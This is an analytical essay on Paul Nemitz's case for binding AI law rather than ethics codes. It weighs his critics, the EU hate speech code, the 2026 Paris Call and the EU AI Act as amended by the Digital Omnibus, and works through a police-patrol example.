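Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the GDPR's limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it hard to assemble large datasets for training AI. A year later he called for a radical simplification of the law, saying it had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for European firms compared with American ones. That figure matches the estimate Demirer and colleagues derived from their model of how firms use data and computing. It covers only the cost of data, which is a small part of most firms' spending.

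Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, answered the wider charge in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that Europe trails the United States in technology for other reasons: a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and too little effort to attract foreign talent. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR applied. The GDPR cannot have caused the original gap, though it could still widen it. Draghi also attributes much of the gap to fragmented markets and scarce capital, so he and Bradford agree on more than their supporters suggest.

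Nemitz cites Bradford but goes further than her evidence allows. In his March 2026 talks, he called the thesis of European overregulation "ideological" and unsupported by evidence, and quoted Draghi's report in praise of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. His better argument is that law changes which innovations are profitable. Environmental rules created a market for cleaner technology, and a company that invests in safety gains little if its rivals may ignore safety. But he also credits the precautionary principle with BioNTech's mRNA vaccine without explaining the connection. The studies of the GDPR are evidence that it had costs, and he would do better to argue that the benefits justified them.

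Martens makes the opposite mistake in expecting the market to punish "lousy AI models" long before regulators can. Customers who abandon a chatbot that serves them badly have much less reason to abandon one that harms somebody else.

### Floridi and Bietti on ethics

Floridi (2018) published a rival view, *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, in the same journal issue as Nemitz's paper. He distinguishes hard ethics, the moral reasoning that shapes or challenges laws, from soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond obeying the law. He calls compliance "necessary but insufficient", as the rules of a game determine which moves are legal but not which are good. A current example from health research is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared AI model without pooling their patients' records. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*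 warns that this can satisfy the GDPR and still cause harm, because insurers may use systems trained on such data to set people's premiums.

Nemitz could agree with nearly all of this, and would probably ask for a law on the premiums. The two men differed more over what to do next. Discussing British AI policy, Floridi thought it might be better to encourage an ethical approach within current legislation than to promote new laws. His article ends with a note that Google funded the research it belongs to, which is the kind of disclosure Nemitz had asked for. Three years later, having served on two of Google's advisory councils, including a very short-lived one on AI ethics in 2019, Floridi concluded that self-regulation "did not work" and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better". Because he had often argued for self-regulation and had taken part in it himself, his conclusion supports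 Nemitz more strongly than anything in Nemitz's own paper.

Floridi's account still helps explain how judges can apply general laws to new technology. They need a way to choose between readings that the text allows equally, and Floridi thinks ethical principles help them choose. Nemitz trusts "wise judges" but does not say where their wisdom comes from.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that technology companies engage in "ethics washing", using a show of ethics to ward off regulation. But she thinks their critics now engage in "ethics bashing", reducing moral philosophy to ethics boards and codes and then dismissing it along with them. These critics treat philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, an alternative to democratic politics, or academic talk detached from practice. Bietti sees it as a method of inquiry that is useful for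 judging any policy, including a proposed law.

Nemitz comes closest to making the second of those mistakes, because he usually sets ethics against democratic process. He is not a clear case, since he calls ethics "a good thing" and criticizes its use as a substitute for law. But when he writes "ethics" he nearly always means codes, and his own belief that people should govern themselves is a moral position. A parliament can pass a bad AI law by a democratic vote, and explaining why it is bad requires the sort of reasoning Bietti defends.

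### The hate speech code

Nemitz's official biographies credit him with leading the Commission's negotiations with American internet companies on a voluntary code of conduct against online hate speech. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in 2016 and promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, walked out of the talks, objecting that the code put companies' terms of service ahead of the law. By Nemitz's later standard they had a point, since deciding which posts to delete affects freedom of expression and is therefore essential.

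He was acting for the Commission, and the content was already illegal, so the code concerned how quickly companies would act on existing law. It also had some success. In the Commission's first check in late 2016, the companies removed 28 per cent of the posts that testers reported. That share rose to 71 per cent in 2020, then fell to 64 per cent in 2022. Over the same two years, the share of reports they reviewed within a day fell from 90 to 64 per cent. The code had no penalties, so the Commission could do little about the decline beyond publishing the results.

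The EU has since tied the code to binding law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A revised code became part of this system on 20 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). Joining is still voluntary, but regulators may now count it as a way of meeting the binding duty. Signatories include Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. The Commission does not list OpenAI as a signatory, but the DSA's stricter duties now apply to it too, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of the largest search engines in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

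The code thus prepared the way for law, as Nemitz says ethics can. This took nearly nine years, and the problem persists. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Appeals Centre Europe, which hears users' complaints about platforms, had found more than 1,700 moderation decisions wrong. That figure covers only cases that users chose to bring, and it includes posts that platforms wrongly deleted as well as ones they wrongly left up.

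### The Paris Call

Governments still turn to voluntary commitments for the most advanced AI. In September 2026, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, and says the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

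The companies promise to disclose their models' known risks and to keep the means to shut a model down, even during training. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks effective enforcement. The Call does poorly on Nemitz's tests because heads of government signed it without a parliamentary vote and no court can enforce it.

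It may still help prepare for law, a role Nemitz accepts for ethics. The signatories want common methods for testing models and classifying incidents, which a later law would need. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. In a country without such standards, that promise requires nothing until someone writes them.

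## What would his AI law require, and how does the EU AI Act compare?

Nemitz ended his 2018 paper by sketching a binding AI law. Its guiding idea is "rule of law, democracy and human rights by design", meaning that developers build these principles into an AI system from the start, as the GDPR already requires them to do with data protection.

### Testing AI like a law

Nemitz expects AI to make or prepare many decisions that people used to make under rules. A program that decides who gets a benefit contains such rules and applies them to thousands of people, so he concludes that AI "must always be treated like the law itself". A law must respect fundamental rights, come from a legitimate procedure, fit with existing law, and be clear and proportionate to its purpose. He wants AI that applies rules to people to meet the same requirements.

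The comparison suits public authorities well but companies less well. If a welfare office's software gives weight to an applicant's postcode, somebody has in effect made a rule about postcodes, and citizens can reasonably ask who authorised it. But no parliament adopts a bank's method of scoring borrowers, so the bank would fail the procedural part of the test on a literal reading.

Engineers could check some of these requirements. They can compare a benefits program's criteria with the statute, test whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men, and confirm that an official can trace and reverse a decision. But they have no comparable way to check whether a program "supports democracy", so his analogy with the building code fails there.

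In the 2026 book, Pfeffer and colleagues concede that protecting democracy is alien to most engineers, because neither their training nor their employers' core business includes it. They are more concrete about concentration of power, which they want technology to prevent by design. For example, Nvidia's CUDA software works perfectly only with Nvidia's own chips, so customers who have written programs for it tend to buy Nvidia chips again. Pfeffer and colleagues want the law to require interoperability, which an engineer can test by running a program on another company's chips.

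### Three levels of impact assessment

To put the idea into practice, Nemitz proposes compulsory impact assessments on three levels:

| Level | Who acts | When | What the public sees | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Experts study the technology, and legislators decide whether it needs a law | Ideally before anyone deploys a high-risk technology | No rule proposed, though European parliaments already share such studies in a database | Nobody, since the study only informs legislation |
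| Developers and users | The developer, and in high-risk cases also the public authority that uses the system | At the latest before release or sale | The assessment, if the system serves public power or wide public use | Public authorities, with deterrent penalties |
| The individual | Anyone affected can demand an explanation | No time limit proposed | Nothing, since the explanation goes to the person | Not specified |

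The first level revives a tradition from the 1970s. Nemitz writes that the US Congress lost its technology assessment office under Ronald Reagan, "an early victory of the anti-science movement". But the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, six years after Reagan left office, when a new Republican majority in Congress cut its funding. The correction matters to his scheme because legislators closed the office themselves, and expert studies help a parliament only if its members want them.

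On the second level, the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for some automated decisions. Nemitz would extend the assessment to cover effects on democracy, the rule of law and all fundamental rights, and would require it even when the system processes no personal data. The duty would apply at least to AI that could be used in exercising public power, in politics or in "services of general use", which would now include every popular chatbot.

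On the third level, people could ask how an AI system works, what logic it follows and how its use affects their interests. Nemitz rejects the companies' claim that such explanations are impossible and points to research on interpretability. He was too confident about that research, since developers still cannot fully trace why a large language model gives a particular answer. His strictest rule would bar authorities from exercising public power through a program whose decisions neither the program nor a human can explain, because authorities must give reasons for their decisions. This rule does not depend on the research succeeding, since an authority could always choose a simpler program.

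### His other rules

Nemitz would first check whether existing law solves a problem, and he expects EU law on discrimination and consumer protection to cope well with AI. He also suggests a general rule that whatever is illegal for a person is illegal for an AI, leaving aside intent and negligence. This would stop a company from arguing that nobody broke the law because software did it. But an act is often illegal only because of the intent behind it. A false statement, for example, is fraud only if the speaker means to deceive. The rule also misses acts that are harmless until a machine performs them on a large scale. Anyone may look at a stranger's photograph online, but the AI Act bans indiscriminate collection of such photographs for face-recognition databases.

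Nemitz would consider borrowing some rules for medicines, including approval before sale and lifelong monitoring. His law on machines in political debate would penalize hiding a machine or letting it impersonate a person, and would require the companies that run the main platforms for debate to ensure disclosure.

### An example: police patrols

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from minimal risk up to nine banned practices. Most duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. General-purpose AI models have their own rules.

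Suppose a police force uses AI to decide how many patrols each district gets. The system learns from the number of reported offences, the time of day and the weather. It uses no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. (Even if it did use personal data, a separate EU directive would govern police work against crime.) Yet the system can harm residents. Officers record more offences where they patrol more, and the system may then send still more patrols to those districts.

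Under Nemitz's scheme, parliament would study this kind of policing before it spread and decide whether it needed a law. The developer would assess the system before selling it and publish the assessment. The police force would add its own assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, for instance by ignoring offences that only patrols discover. A supervisory authority could punish failure to do this. A resident whom officers kept stopping could ask how the system worked and how it affected him.

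The AI Act would probably require almost none of this. Its ban on crime prediction and its list of high-risk police uses both concern individuals. The software would become high-risk if it also sent cars to emergency calls, because the Act lists emergency dispatch separately. Some uncertainty remains because the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the system is not high-risk, the force has to support its staff's AI literacy but does not have to give the public an impact assessment or an explanation.

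### The AI Act compared

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Several of the Act's provisions resemble what Nemitz proposed in 2018, but that does not show that he caused them. For example, the fundamental rights assessment looks like his second level, but Parliament introduced it, as Pfeffer and colleagues mention, and Nemitz worked for the Commission.

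Article 27 requires that assessment of public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the supervisory authority. The assessment is narrower than Nemitz's version because it covers fundamental rights but not democracy as such, and because it doesn't apply to developers, who have only a separate duty to manage risks. Public bodies publish a summary in an EU database, but police and migration authorities register in a closed section without a summary.

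Article 50, on transparency, goes further than he asked by requiring chatbots to reveal that they are machines in any conversation, not just a political one, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Organisations must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a campaign could publish large amounts of unlabelled AI-written argument. Article 50 also does not require platforms to identify the machines among their users. The Digital Services Act only requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create, and labelling deepfakes is one possible measure.

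The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies even when no personal data is involved, which matches Nemitz's third level. But it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and only when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which may be less than the full logic Nemitz wants explained.

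The EU AI Act's monitoring rules are close to Nemitz's medicines model. Articles 72 and 73 require developers of high-risk systems to track how those systems perform after sale and to report serious incidents. The Act's approval rules are much weaker, because developers of most listed high-risk systems certify themselves. Outside bodies examine only some biometric systems, and products that already need an outside check under product law, such as many medical devices.

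Articles 51 to 55 require developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk can include harm to "society as a whole", so these duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring an assessment of effects on democracy. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but no authority has to approve a model before release.

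Nothing in the Act corresponds to Nemitz's first level. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but no parliament has to study a new technology before companies release it.

### What Nemitz thinks of the Act

In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of general-purpose models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Nemitz's 2018 objection to codes that nobody can enforce also applies to their proposal. The final Act kept binding duties for these models and made a code of practice one voluntary way to show compliance.

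The EU AI Act names democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law in its statement of purpose, but its detailed duties for high-risk systems mostly concern health, safety and fundamental rights. Pfeffer and colleagues are therefore generous when they call it "revolutionary" that the Act obliges developers to protect all three.

Their main complaint is that companies may release AI to billions of people without an outside check. This is true of general-purpose models, but they also claim a "complete absence" of such checks for high-risk AI, which overlooks the rules on medical devices and biometrics. They want checks before sale to be as normal for AI as they are for cars and houses. Yet they dismiss state AI safety institutes because, they argue, taxpayers bear costs that companies should pay. (They credit the idea to Boris Johnson, but Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute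 in 2023.) Outside checks need expert testers, and these institutes are an obvious place to find them. Charging developers for the checks would answer the objection about cost, and the amended Act already does this for some high-risk systems.

The book's other main criticism concerns enforcement. The authors find it unclear whether someone who complains to an authority can go to court to make it act. They would remove the authority's discretion in at least some cases involving fundamental rights. They also want civil society to be able to sue, but do not mention that Article 110 of the Act already allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions under it. Such actions would not help in the police example, because the people affected are not consumers.

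They regard the EU AI Act as a first step that only averts danger. They think the next step should be a legal duty for AI and platforms to respect fundamental rights, support democracy and obey the law by design.

### The Digital Omnibus

Instead, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen the rules through its Digital Omnibus, which has one part on AI and another on data. In *EU digital policy in 2025*, a chapter FEPS published in January 2026, Nemitz treats the proposal as a sign that the EU has lost its strategic orientation. He thinks Europe has written exemplary laws and is now weakening them under pressure from business and the Trump administration. His other examples of lost orientation are European police forces buying Palantir's software and the Commission relying on Microsoft and Amazon.

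In its explanatory text, published on the parliamentary exchange platform IPEX, the Commission justified the AI part by arguing that member states were late in naming authorities and that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Companies would therefore have to spend more to comply with duties whose details nobody had settled.

Nemitz replies that companies had enough time to prepare and that industry representatives are blocking the standards. If a law cannot apply until the standards exist, whoever delays them can suspend a democratic decision. This objection is serious, but it does not explain why governments were late in naming authorities. The delay also shows a weakness in "by design", because engineers needed the standards to turn a general duty to protect rights into requirements they could build and test. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications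 when standards are late, and doing so earlier would have helped both sides.

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for listed high-risk uses, including the fundamental rights assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postpones those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Nemitz's chapter overstates the delay, putting it at two to three years. The delay will still have some lasting effects, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 86 kept its original date, but it depends on the high-risk rules and will probably have little effect before they apply.

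The Omnibus regulation also tightens the Act. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or if their makers fail to take reasonable precautions. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises and impose fines. In January Nemitz had asked for "a unified and well-resourced AI Office", and the regulation moves towards a unified one. The European Union also promised the office adequate resources, but left the amount to the normal budget procedure.

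Nemitz also criticises the voluntary codes, reporting critics' view that they are "toothless" and amount to ethics washing. This is partly unfair to the code for general-purpose models, because the duties behind it are binding whether or not a company signs. But the Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to approve that code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover that Nemitz mentions apply only to banned practices.

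The data part, which would amend the GDPR, has moved more slowly. The Council did not hold a vote planned for 29 June 2026 because of disagreement about the content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the data part was still under negotiation after the AI part took effect. The Commission argues that the changes would clarify the law and estimated that its wider digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

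The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies train AI on such data without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". Nemitz takes most of his objections from NOYB, the privacy group he helps to govern, though he does not mention this connection in the chapter. NOYB argues that people would rarely know a company was using their data, so they could hardly object. It also expects the changes to help large companies more than small ones, because the new wording would require expensive legal advice.

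Nemitz has good reason to complain that the Commission skipped a thorough impact assessment. But the Omnibus at least lets legislators vote on whether companies may train AI on everyone's data, a question the GDPR left open.

Many companies think the Act still regulates too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. A maker of recruitment software, for instance, must manage risks and keep records under the AI Act and also meet the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The Omnibus addresses some of these complaints. It moves AI in machinery to the machinery law, lets firms reuse parts of a data protection assessment, and extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

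Overlapping requirements are the companies' best argument, because legislators can remove duplicate paperwork without weakening anyone's rights. Nemitz's scheme would add paperwork, since every widely used AI service would need an assessment even if nobody had identified a particular danger. The cost would depend on what the assessment must contain, which his paper leaves to the legislature.
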